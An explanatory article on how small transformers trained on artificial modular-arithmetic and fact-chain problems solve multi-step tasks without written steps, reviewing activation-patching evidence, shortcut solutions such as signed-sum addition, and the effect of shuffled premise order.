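# Multi-step arithmetic without written steps: what transformers learn in controlled training

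## What is implicit multi-step reasoning, and why study it in artificial problems?

Implicit multi-step reasoning occurs when a language model answers a question that takes several linked steps without writing any of them down. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with explicit reasoning, in which the model first writes out its intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought.

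Much of the research uses transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers train small transformers on artificial arithmetic problems or invented facts, have them answer without writing out any steps, and then examine the networks to find out how they computed the answers. A correct answer does not show whether the network worked out each intermediate value in turn or learned a shortcut, a computation that gives the right answer on most training problems without following the chain of steps.

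The running example is a small problem from *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It gives three equations, called premises: a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3 and c = 4 + b. The task is to find c. Solving the equations in order gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. A model that reasons explicitly writes all three values, while one that reasons implicitly writes only "9". On this problem, a network can also get 9 by adding the numbers with their signs (6 + 2 - 3 + 4), which doesn't require finding a or b.

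### What happens in one forward pass

A transformer works on tokens, the units that software splits text into before the network receives it. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In the arithmetic problems of Lin and colleagues, every number, letter and sign is one token, so a premise such as "a=6+2," takes six.

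The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors at other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. The running total at one position across the layers is called the residual stream at that position. After the top layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the output token comes from those scores. One run through this process is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token.

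Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. In the running example, the position at the end of the first premise has access to both 6 and 2, so its residual stream can hold their sum, 8. Positions in the second premise can then use that 8, but only in a layer above the one that produced it, and positions in the third premise can use the resulting 5 only in a higher layer still. A network that follows the chain therefore computes each successive step later in the text and in a higher layer. If the premises come in reverse, with c = 4 + b first, no position inside that premise can produce c, because b's value comes later in the text, so c has to be computed at a later position.

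The number of layers is fixed before training starts, which limits how much sequential computation the network can do before it answers. The small GPT-2 network that Lin and colleagues use (GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model) has twelve layers, and it uses the same twelve for a three-step problem as for a thirty-step one.

### Why written steps add computation

When a model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer on the next forward pass. After writing "a = 8", the model can read the 8 as input and needs only a subtraction to write "b = 5". It can therefore do three short calculations in sequence instead of fitting them all into one forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe written tokens as the only route by which information in a standard transformer gets from later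 layers back to earlier ones.

What written steps buy is serial computation, meaning operations that must wait for each other's results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the basic relation: without written steps the depth of the network bounds the number of serial computations, and with T written steps the number can rise to T. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put a figure on the depth of a single pass. They count the longest chain of elementary two-input operations and find that for a standard transformer it is roughly

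L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For twelve layers, vectors of length 768 and a text of 1,024 tokens this comes to about 800. Doubling the number of layers doubles the figure, while doubling the length of the vectors adds only four operations per layer. Size alone, in other words, buys very little serial depth. A looped transformer gets more by applying the same layers several times within one forward pass, and its depth grows with the number of loops.

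Complexity theorists have formalised the same idea in theorems, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarises. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. If the number of written tokens can grow polynomially with input length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, a class that theorists believe is much larger. If the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically, the transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

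These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit. They don't rule out a twelve-layer network doing three sums in one pass, or guarantee that it would learn to do so through training.

### Three ways to train the model

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) distinguishes two uses of written steps. During training, they provide supervision by showing the model the intermediate results. When the model later answers a question, they serve as a scratchpad. Three training regimes combine these uses differently.

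Direct training uses only pairs of a question x and an answer y, and raises the probability P(y | x). The model gets neither the supervision nor the scratchpad. Training with written steps z provides both, and raises P(z, y | x). Stepwise internalization provides the supervision and then takes the scratchpad away. The model first learns to write the full chain, as in training with written steps. The researchers then delete the written tokens from the front, a few at a time, and continue training until only the answer remains and the objective is the same as in direct training.

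| Regime | Target early in training | Target late in training | Output at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Training with written steps | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 |
| Stepwise internalization | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | 9 | 9 |

At test time, a directly trained model and an internalized one do the same task with the same number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues classify folding written steps into a forward pass as a change that adds no depth. So if one of two networks with the same architecture succeeds where the other fails, the reason lies in what training found, not in the network's capacity. In multiplication, however, an answer with several digits takes several forward passes, one per token. Each pass receives the digits already written, so even an "immediate" answer involves a little feedback.

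### Why researchers make up the problems

Suppose a model correctly answers "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" It may have gone from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Or its training text may have mentioned the song and Ono together so often that the model didn't need the middle step. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance on such questions fell by nearly a factor of three after the experimenters removed these direct associations.

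School mathematics has a similar problem. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, argue that nobody can certify that a model's internet training text doesn't contain a given test problem, or the same problem with different numbers. GSM8K, the standard collection of grade-school word problems, also has only about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch. So they wrote a program that generates word problems. Its harder setting allows at least 90 trillion distinct solution templates, far too many for a network with about 100 million adjustable weights to memorise. They assigned every template a number, trained on one range of numbers and tested on the rest, so no test problem shared its template with a training problem.

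Lin and colleagues use a stricter filter. If "f=1+2, s=3-f" occurs in the training data, they exclude "a=1+2, b=3-a, c=b+5" from the test, because a model that remembered the result of the first two steps would have only one left to do. This kind of control also lets experimenters choose how the test problems differ from the training problems. In-distribution test problems are new but built like the training problems. Out-of-distribution problems differ in a specified way, such as having six or seven steps when no training problem had more than five.

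Both groups use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Results wrap round to stay between 0 and 22, so 17 + 13 gives 7 and 3 - 8 gives 18. The running example stays within that range, so its answer is 9 with or without the rule. Ye and colleagues chose the rule to avoid mistakes in calculating with large numbers. Lin and colleagues add that it keeps each number to a single token. When a model fails, the cause is therefore more likely to be in linking the steps than in the individual calculations. The baseline for guessing uniformly among the 23 possible answers is about 4 percent accuracy.

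Invented data can mislead too. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, warn of both spurious successes, which come from memorisation, and spurious failures, in which a model may fail only because the artificial set-up is so unlike the way developers train large models. A failure in a small network trained from scratch therefore does not by itself show that transformers in general are unable to learn the task.

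### Numbers in the prompt and facts in the weights

There are two kinds of experiments. In arithmetic chains such as the running example, the prompt (the text that the model receives) contains all the premises. The values are new each time, and the model has to learn only the procedure.

In fact chains the prompt contains just the question, and the model must supply the facts from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, illustrate the form with "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964". Each of these is an atomic fact, a single stored link between two items. Together they yield an inferred fact, that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Each link is one hop, and Michelle, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity that ends the first hop and starts the second. For their experiments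 Wang and colleagues replace real people with randomly generated entities and relations. They train on all the atomic facts and on some of the inferred ones, and test on inferred facts that they held back. (In their networks the ability to combine facts shows up only long after the model has fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking.)

The two families differ in where the network can get the information it needs. Attention can fetch a number from the prompt at any layer, but a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. The first hop may produce the bridge entity after the layer that holds the second fact. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a first fact in the 20th layer and a second in the 10th.

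Their own experiment is the best reason not to apply results from one family to the other, because even within fact chains, success depended on how the model had acquired each fact. They took four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and trained them further on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The models learned the single facts and could combine them with written steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. Models could combine two invented facts without written steps when both appeared in the same prompt or the same training document. They also succeeded when one of the two was a real-world fact from their original training.

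### Three tools for looking inside

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from a changed input to see whether the output depends on it. In the running example, the experimenter runs the network on the original problem, whose answer is 9, and on a copy that begins a = 7 + 2, whose answer is 10, and saves the internal states from the second run. The experimenter then runs the original problem again, replacing the state at a chosen layer and position with its saved counterpart. If the score for 9 drops, the answer depended on that state. Lin and colleagues measure the drop as a fraction of the original score and repeat the swap across layers and positions to map the route that information takes to the output. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the method can show that a state is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour,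 depending on the direction of the swap, but only for the difference between the two chosen prompts. They add that backup components may partly hide the effect.

A linear probe is a simple predictor that the experimenter trains separately to read some quantity from the network's internal states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. Here, the experimenter might use a probe to predict the value of b from the vector at the end of the second premise, across thousands of problems. Success shows that a linear predictor can read the value there, but not that the network uses it. The value may also be present when the probe fails, since a more flexible predictor may still find it, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

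The logit lens needs no extra training. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and converts it into vocabulary scores as if it came from the top layer. If "5" ranks first at a middle layer, the network has probably computed b by then. The lens shows which token scores highest for an intermediate state, but not whether later layers use that state, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it is systematically biased towards some vocabulary items. Wang and colleagues therefore use the lens to label the states in their network and a form of patching to test which states affect the answer.

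## Can a transformer work through a chain of sums when the premises come in order?

A transformer can do this, at least for chains of up to seven sums. Lin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on problems whose premises always came in the order of calculation. The training data contained no written intermediate steps, yet the network solved new problems almost without error, and experiments on its internal states indicate that it computes the intermediate values one after another. However, the ordering makes the problems easier, because each premise uses the result of the one before it and the network never has to look up a variable by name.

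### The network and its training problems

The network is a standard twelve-layer GPT-2, except that Lin and colleagues used rotary position embeddings because they wanted it to handle problems longer than those in its training data. Ordinary GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so the vectors for positions beyond the longest training problem would be untrained. Rotary embeddings instead make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

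The problems come from templates that fix the numbers and signs but leave the variable names blank. The first step combines two numbers, and each later step combines the previous result with a new number. There are 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, plus all the possible one-step problems. Addition and subtraction are equally likely, and in later steps the variable is equally likely to come before or after the sign. So in a quarter of the later steps, the variable is the subtrahend (the quantity being subtracted), as in b = 3 - a.

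Random letters fill the blanks, so alphabetical order gives no clue to the order of calculation. Each template appears with two different sets of letters, for a total of about 202,000 training problems. This is a small sample, since tens of billions of five-step templates are possible. Test problems must also pass the filter described earlier.

Putting the premises in order was evidently not enough to make the network learn the procedure; it also needed to see each template with a second set of letters. In early experiments each template had only one set, and the network failed even on its own training templates when the letters changed. Adjusting the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) didn't help. With two sets, the network could solve both the renamed problems and the new ones. One plausible reason is that a single set of letters works as a label for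 its problem, so the network can attach an answer to the label and skip the calculation.

### Accuracy on new problems

The network trained for 100,000 updates, with 1,600 problems in each. It reached 100 percent accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It also reached 99 percent on six-step problems and nearly 90 percent on seven-step problems, although it had not trained on either length.

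Neither memorised answers nor the shortcut of adding the numbers with their signs can explain these results. The shortcut goes wrong when a step subtracts a variable. Only about 32 percent of five-step problems have no such step, so the shortcut would solve about that share, plus any it got right by chance. Lin and colleagues also grouped the seven-step problems by the number of subtracted variables, from zero to four, and accuracy varied only slightly.

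### Following one number through the layers

High accuracy is still compatible with more than one method. The network might gather all the numbers at the end of the text and combine them there, or it might compute a, then b, then c. To find out which, Lin and colleagues used activation patching, taking the substitute states from a copy of the problem with a different first number. They measured the patching effect of each substitution as

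PE = (logit_clean(r) − logit_patched(r)) / logit_clean(r),

where r is the correct answer to the original problem and a logit is the raw score that the network gives a token. "Clean" is the original run and "patched" is the run with the substitution. An effect of 0 means that the substituted states made no difference, while an effect near 1 means that the correct answer lost almost all of its score.

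Lin and colleagues averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen problems and mapped them by layer and position. Their published map is for six-step problems, one step longer than any in training. The large effects cluster at the ends of the steps and run along a diagonal, from early steps in early layers to late steps in late layers. In the running example, changing 6 to 7 would first alter the state at the end of a = 6 + 2, then at the end of b = a - 3 in a slightly later layer, and then at the end of c = 4 + b. Changing the first sign instead of the first number gave a similar map.

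A network that follows the chain should show this pattern. If the network gathered the numbers only at the end, the first number's effect would stay at that number's position until the final token picked it up, and the ends of the intermediate steps would hardly matter.

### Changing the numbers but not the result

The diagonal shows where information travels, but not what the information is. The state at the end of the second premise might hold the value of b, or it might hold the separate numbers 6, 2 and 3 for use later on. Lin and colleagues therefore compared two ways of changing the first two steps, one that leaves the intermediate result as it was and one that alters it. Applied to the running example, the comparison looks like this:

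| Version | First premise | Second premise | Third premise | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 6 + 2 | b = a - 3 | c = 4 + b | 5 | 9 |
| Same b | a = 6 + 4 | b = a - 5 | c = 4 + b | 5 | 9 |
| Different b | a = 6 + 4 | b = a - 1 | c = 4 + b | 9 | 13 |

If later steps use only the value of b, states from the "same b" version should have an effect during the first two steps and little effect from the third step on, because the third step receives a 5 either way. The experiment showed this pattern. When the intermediate result also changed, the effect stayed strong where it had faded before. The second step therefore passes on mainly its result.

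This kind of test gives stronger evidence than finding an intermediate value with a linear probe. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained a transformer to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with a third input, D, specifying which digit. Probes could read the intermediate values of a staged calculation from the network's states. But a search for the parts of the network that affected the answer found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which combined only late. So the network apparently did not calculate in the stages that the probes suggested.

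### Limiting how far back attention reaches

Lin and colleagues also limited attention to a fixed number of recent tokens and measured accuracy on five-step problems. With a window of six tokens, the length of one premise, the comma closing each premise could attend only to that premise, and the network completely lost its ability to solve the problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once the window reached the end of the previous premise. The largest window they tried was ten tokens.

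With a six-token window, the tokens near the start of a premise can still reach the end of the previous one, so information could in principle move in short hops from layer to layer. The collapse suggests that the trained network hasn't learned to do this and depends on a direct link to the end of the previous premise. The recovery with a ten-token window is hard to reconcile with a network that collects all the numbers at the end, because the last token still can't reach the early numbers directly.

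A restriction of this kind might simply disrupt a network that trained without it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, raise this concern about any intervention that puts a model into states unlike those in its training. But general disruption would not explain why accuracy returned while the window was still much shorter than the problem.

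When Lin and colleagues patched the two parts of each layer separately, attention mattered most in the middle layers and the feed-forward networks mattered most in the early and final ones. They suggest that the early feed-forward networks strengthen the features of the numbers and signs, attention carries the intermediate results from step to step, and the last feed-forward networks raise the score of the correct answer. This explanation doesn't establish which part performs the modular addition and subtraction.

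### How much the patching map can prove

Each substitution in the main map replaced a block of states covering two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens. Lin and colleagues first tried single layers but found only small effects, perhaps because the network spreads a result over several states. Replacing blocks can make a computation look more concentrated than it is. In an experiment on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. They advise researchers to start with single layers and to read any block result as the joint effect of the whole block. Lin and colleagues found broadly the same route with other block sizes. The map is good evidence for a path through the ends of the steps, but it doesn't locate the value of b at one layer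 and one token.

Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the original answer and the changed problem's answer, because some parts of a network raise the scores of many tokens at once. This measure can't work in the "same b" comparison, where both problems have the same answer. Lin and colleagues therefore used only the correct answer's score, after checking that the two measures gave similar maps when the first number was changed.

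It is harder to tell whether another algorithm could produce the same evidence. One candidate works out the sign of every number before adding. Suppose the second premise of the running example is b = 3 - a. Then c = 4 + 3 - 6 - 2 = -1, which is 22 modulo 23. The signs of 6 and 2 are reversed because one later step subtracts a. A network could count these reversals for each number and then add all the numbers at once, without computing b. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, show that a fixed number of layers can, in theory, solve a closely related problem that combines reversals with counting modulo 3. The same reasoning applies to sums modulo 23.

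Another possible method merges neighbouring steps in pairs. "Subtract 3" and "add 4" become "add 1", and each further layer merges longer stretches. Li and colleagues found evidence of this method in transformers they trained to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, but no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Step-by-step simulation was unlikely on their task because it needs one layer per rearrangement, or about 100 layers. The chains used by Lin and colleagues are short enough to simulate this way in twelve layers.

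Neither candidate algorithm fits the ordered-sum network well. Adding everything at once requires long-distance attention, which the network evidently doesn't depend on. Pairwise merging would carry the first number from step 1 to step 2 and then straight to step 4, so patching the end of step 3 should have little effect, but the observed effects appear at the end of each step. Still, Li and colleagues caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a given algorithm. They also found that training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different mechanisms, so another network trained in the same way as the one Lin and colleagues examined might work differently inside.

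### Step-by-step reasoning or a fixed routine?

Lin and colleagues call the network's behaviour both step-by-step reasoning and a fixed pattern that it has learned, and both descriptions fit. The network seems to compute each intermediate value and use it in the next step, so it follows the chain of arithmetic. But it can find each input by position alone. The running example could equally read "6 + 2, then subtract 3, then add 4", since the letters only show which side of the minus sign the previous result goes on. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no need to track the variables, because "they must come from the previous step".

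A small change to the running example would separate the two skills. If the last premise were c = 4 + a, a network that follows names would answer 12, while one that always uses the latest result would answer 9. The ordered data contain no problems of this kind, so perfect accuracy on them can't show whether the network is able to follow names. (When Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises during training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 percent.)

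Later work tends to drop the distinction. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites the paper only for the finding that implicit multi-step arithmetic in models trained from scratch relies on shortcuts. That summary is too harsh for the ordered problems, where the routine is narrow but produces the right intermediate values and works on chains longer than any in training.

However, a network may not keep every intermediate value even when the task is ordered. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a three-layer transformer that produces six internal vectors before its answer, in place of written steps. At each step, the network must multiply the running value by a new number and add 1, modulo 50. With two or three steps, the intermediate values appeared in the internal vectors. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did.

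Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so much of the earlier calculation no longer affects the answer and the network can rely on the last steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number except zero loses no information. Accuracy fell in that case, and evidence of intermediate values weakened or disappeared. Addition and subtraction modulo 23 also lose no information, so Lin and colleagues' network could not have reached its accuracy by keeping only the last few numbers. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because Liang and Pan used a smaller network, a harder operation and a training method that includes written steps.

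A network of this size can learn to follow variable names from one line to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a twelve-layer transformer, similar to GPT-2 and also with rotary embeddings, on short programs with lines such as b = 8 and q = b. The last line asks for the value of one variable. Finding it requires following up to four assignments, and the program also contains lines that don't help. At first the network guessed among the numbers, with about 12 percent accuracy. It then learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56 percent. Eventually it learned to follow the names and got more than 99.9 percent of new programs right.

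For programs whose answer was not in the first two lines, patching showed the value passing from one assignment to the next through the middle and upper layers. The model still used its earlier heuristic of taking the number from the first line, but this newer mechanism overrode it when necessary. These programs involve no arithmetic, and each variable gets its value before another line uses it, so they are easier in some ways than shuffled sums. But they suggest that if the ordered-sum network can't look up names, it is probably because its training problems never required it to.

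## What goes wrong when the order of the premises varies?

When the premises can come in any order, the result a step needs may be anywhere in the problem, so a network that follows the chain has to find it by name. Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of twelve-layer network, again from scratch, on shuffled versions of their problems. It reached 100 percent on two-step problems but only about 40 percent on five-step ones. Most of the five-step problems it solved can also be solved by adding the numbers with their signs, so it had probably learned that shortcut instead of learning to follow the chain. Networks that started from pretrained weights did much better, but their errors followed a different pattern.

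### Accuracy on shuffled problems

The premises of a five-step problem can come in 120 orders. For each template, Lin and colleagues used up to five orders, chosen at random, which gave about 850,000 training problems instead of 202,000. The question always came last. They then tested the network on problems in forward order (the order of calculation), reverse order and random order.

| Test order | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
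|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100% | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Reverse | 100% | 81% | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Random | 100% | 83% | 53% | 37% | 23% |

The order used in the test made little difference. The forward results are the most surprising, because a network of the same design solves these problems perfectly when it trains only on forward order, so twelve layers and causal attention are enough. The mixed training data included forward problems, though only about one in 120 of the five-step problems, and the network didn't learn the step-by-step routine for those either.

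Accuracy did depend on the number of steps in which the variable is the subtrahend, as in b = 3 - a. The next table gives the accuracy on five-step problems, where up to four steps can have this form. The share of problems with each number of such steps follows from the one-in-four chance that each step after the first has this form.

| Variables subtracted | Share of five-step problems | Forward | Reverse | Random |
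|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 42% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 21% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Weighting the forward column by the shares gives about 39 percent, close to the measured 43 percent. Problems with no subtracted variable contribute three-quarters of that estimate. Lin and colleagues call the pattern the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight" and report a similar drop in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they must answer immediately.

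### Why adding the signed numbers works, and where it breaks

A little algebra shows why one form of subtraction matters so much. Let v₁ be the result of the first step, v₂ the result of the second, and so on, and let n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on be the numbers in the premises. Every problem then has this form:

v₁ = n₀ + t₁n₁

vₖ = sₖvₖ₋₁ + tₖnₖ

Here s and t are each +1 or -1, and all results are modulo 23. The previous result has sign s, and the new number has sign t. The forms a + 3 and 3 + a both have s = +1 and t = +1, while a - 3 has s = +1 and t = -1. Only 3 - a has s = -1.

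Substituting each step into the next gives, for a three-step problem,

v₃ = t₃n₃ + s₃t₂n₂ + s₃s₂(n₀ + t₁n₁).

If every s is +1, this is n₀ + t₁n₁ + t₂n₂ + t₃n₃. Each number keeps the sign in front of it in its own premise, and the order of addition doesn't matter. A network can therefore compute the answer without using the variable names or the order of the premises. In the running example, where b = a - 3, the sum is 9 whichever premise comes first.

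A single s of -1 reverses the sign of every number that comes earlier in the chain. With b = 3 - a as the second premise, the right answer is -1, or 22 modulo 23, but adding the numbers with their written signs gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. To get the right answer without computing b, the network would have to determine which numbers come before the subtraction in the chain. In a shuffled problem, it can't tell this from their positions in the text.

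The four problems below all begin with a = 6 + 2. The first two use the same numbers and operations in a different order, and so do the last two.

| Second step | Third step | c |
|---|---|---|
| b = a - 3 | c = 4 + b | 9 |
| b = 4 + a | c = b - 3 | 9 |
| b = 3 - a | c = 4 + b | 22 |
| b = 4 + a | c = 3 - b | 14 |

Blanking out the names and shuffling the premises makes the problem whose answer is 22 indistinguishable from the one whose answer is 14, because only the names show which step comes first. The two problems whose answer is 9 also become indistinguishable, but confusing them doesn't change the answer.

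The algebra also gives the rate at which the shortcut should succeed by luck. If one variable is subtracted, the signed sum differs from the true answer by twice the value of that variable. Modulo 23, the difference is zero only if the variable is zero, which happens in about one problem in 23, or 4 percent of the time. The rate is the same when two or more variables are subtracted. On five-step problems of this last kind, the network's accuracy was between 2 and 5 percent, about what the shortcut would achieve.

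With one subtracted variable the network did better than that, so it had learned something more. On three-step problems of this kind it scored 83 percent in forward order and 73 percent in the other two. On four-step problems the figures were 33, 15 and 23 percent. One possible reason is that short problems require little or no tracking of names. The first step is recognisable because it contains two numbers. In a two-step problem the other premise must then be the last step. In a three-step problem the question names the variable of the last step, and the remaining premise must be the middle one. A longer chain has several middle premises, and the network has to match names between them to put them in order. (This doesn't explain everything, since accuracy on three-step problems with two subtracted variables was only 15 to 35 percent.)

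Accuracy was also clearly higher in forward order on some of these problems. With two subtracted variables in a three-step problem, it was 35 percent in forward order and 15 percent in reverse. A model that only computed a signed sum would do equally badly in both. Lin and colleagues conclude that premise order has no significant effect, which is true of overall accuracy, but accuracy did differ by order on the problems where the shortcut fails.

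### Evidence from activation patching

If a network adds the numbers directly, the effect of changing the first number should reach the answer without passing through the variables. Lin and colleagues tested this with activation patching. The network trained from scratch was too inaccurate for this, so they fine-tuned the pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on the shuffled problems. They worked mainly with three-step problems because the network couldn't fully learn longer ones.

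The researchers changed the first number of each problem and compared four forms of a later step: 3 + a, a + 3, a - 3 and 3 - a. With the first three forms, only the states at the number tokens and at the output affected the answer in all three premise orders. With 3 - a, the state at the variable token a also affected the answer. In four-step problems, changing only the form of the second step also made a clear difference.

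The most informative comparison is between 3 + a and 3 - a, which differ by one token and have the variable in the same place. In 3 + a, the network apparently doesn't use the variable. In 3 - a, information about the first number reaches the variable's position and then affects the answer. Lin and colleagues infer that the network needs the variable's value here. The experiment doesn't show the form of that information, which could be the value 8, the value -8 or the separate numbers 6 and 2.

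These maps support the claim that the network adds numbers directly when it can, and suggest that it does something closer to following the chain when direct addition would fail. They come from a pretrained network that is considerably more accurate than the one trained from scratch, so they can't show that the less accurate network works the same way.

### How causal attention makes shuffling costly

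In forward order, each step's result is available just before the next step uses it, always at the same distance. Shuffling removes this regularity. Suppose the running example is reversed, as c = 4 + b, b = a - 3, a = 6 + 2. The network can't compute c or b when it reads their premises, and it can compute a = 8 only at the end of the third. It then has to go back to the premise that uses a to get b = 5, and to the one that uses b to get c = 9.

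These calculations must happen at the few remaining tokens, in successively higher layers, whereas in forward order they would be spread across the ends of the premises. Reverse order doesn't necessarily require more layers, since a forward chain also needs a higher layer for each new result. But attention must now select the right premise by name, and in random order the path through the premises changes from problem to problem.

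The network could also merge the first two premises into c = a + 1, as in the pairwise method that Li and colleagues found, and later fill in the value of a. It would then have to store a rule instead of a number. Each rule consists of a sign and an amount to add, so there are 46 possible rules modulo 23, and the result of combining two of them can depend on their order.

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) show in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a causal transformer can't avoid the problem by sorting the premises in place and then applying the forward routine. They give a simplified transformer a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, and require it to reproduce the original sequence in its internal states. Undoing a shuffle requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, and causal attention never passes information in that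 direction, so adding layers doesn't help. Two layers are enough, however, if attention can run in both directions or if blank tokens after the input leave room for the sorted copy.

Shuffled sums are still possible under the theorem, because the network needs to produce only one number, at the end of the text, where all the premises are visible. But it rules out the most obvious way to reuse the forward routine, at least without extra positions after the premises. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) likewise got more accurate direct answers to logic problems when the premises could attend to one another in both directions.

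Forward order is not always the easiest for a causal network. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that require only lookups. Each fact is a pair such as (1, 2) or (2, 3), and the network gets a starting item and must return the item a fixed number of links away. A three-layer transformer trained on these chains and tested on pairs that did not occur in training solved all the three-step problems but only 46 percent of the four-step ones.

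On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90 percent when the third fact came after both the second and the fourth, and about 20 percent otherwise. When the third fact comes after both, its position can collect them in the same layer because both are already visible. In forward order the fourth fact comes too late for this, so forward problems belong to the group with 20 percent accuracy. According to Tian and colleagues' theory, no order allows fewer steps than forward order for a given number of layers.

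The look-up network and the network trained on shuffled sums therefore fail differently. The look-up network's accuracy depends heavily on how the facts are arranged, as expected if the limit is how far information can travel through three layers. On shuffled sums, accuracy depends little on test order overall but heavily on the form of the subtraction. Restricted information flow may have made the chain harder to learn, but the errors look more like those of a network computing a signed sum.

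### Shuffled chains that networks can solve

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the shuffled-sum experiment, but other researchers have trained transformers on shuffled chains with simpler operations, and some of those networks succeeded. The earliest such task is LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), which Zhang, Backurs and colleagues introduced in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022). The network must give the value of every variable in a problem such as d = -c, b = -a, c = +b, a = +1, where the answers are a = 1, b = -1, c = -1 and d = 1.

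Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT on shuffled chains of twelve variables. BERT is an early Google language model, and ALBERT is a version that uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it a looped transformer. Both learned to solve new chains of the same length, so shuffled premises alone don't prevent a transformer from learning to solve long chains.

Three differences from the sums could explain this success. Attention in BERT and ALBERT runs in both directions, so these models can use later premises when processing an earlier one. The training data also gave the correct value of every variable, not only the last one. Finally, each step only keeps or reverses a sign, with no numbers to add. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

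Even with all these advantages, both networks began with a shortcut. They learned the last variable in the chain earlier than almost all the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have counted the minus signs. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. This is the same algebra as before without the added numbers, so the answer is a product of signs, which can be multiplied in any order.

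Counting signs works for the end of the chain but not for a variable in the middle, because the network must first know which signs come before that variable. In the shuffled sums, the answer is always the value at the end of the chain. Adding targets for the intermediate variables would penalise a network that had learned only to count signs. The forward-order network didn't need such targets, but they might help when the order varies.

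Zhang and colleagues also found that the shortcut can make a network worse at learning the rest of the chain. They trained networks on only the first five variables and the last one, and tested them on the six in between. Accuracy was much lower than when they trained networks on the first six variables and left out the last, so that the networks had no opportunity to count all the signs.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared BERT and ALBERT again, with shorter chains, in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*. They trained both models on shuffled chains of four variables and tested them on chains of six. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the fourth variable. On the fifth and sixth, BERT fell to about 50 percent, the rate for guessing between two values, while ALBERT continued to do well.

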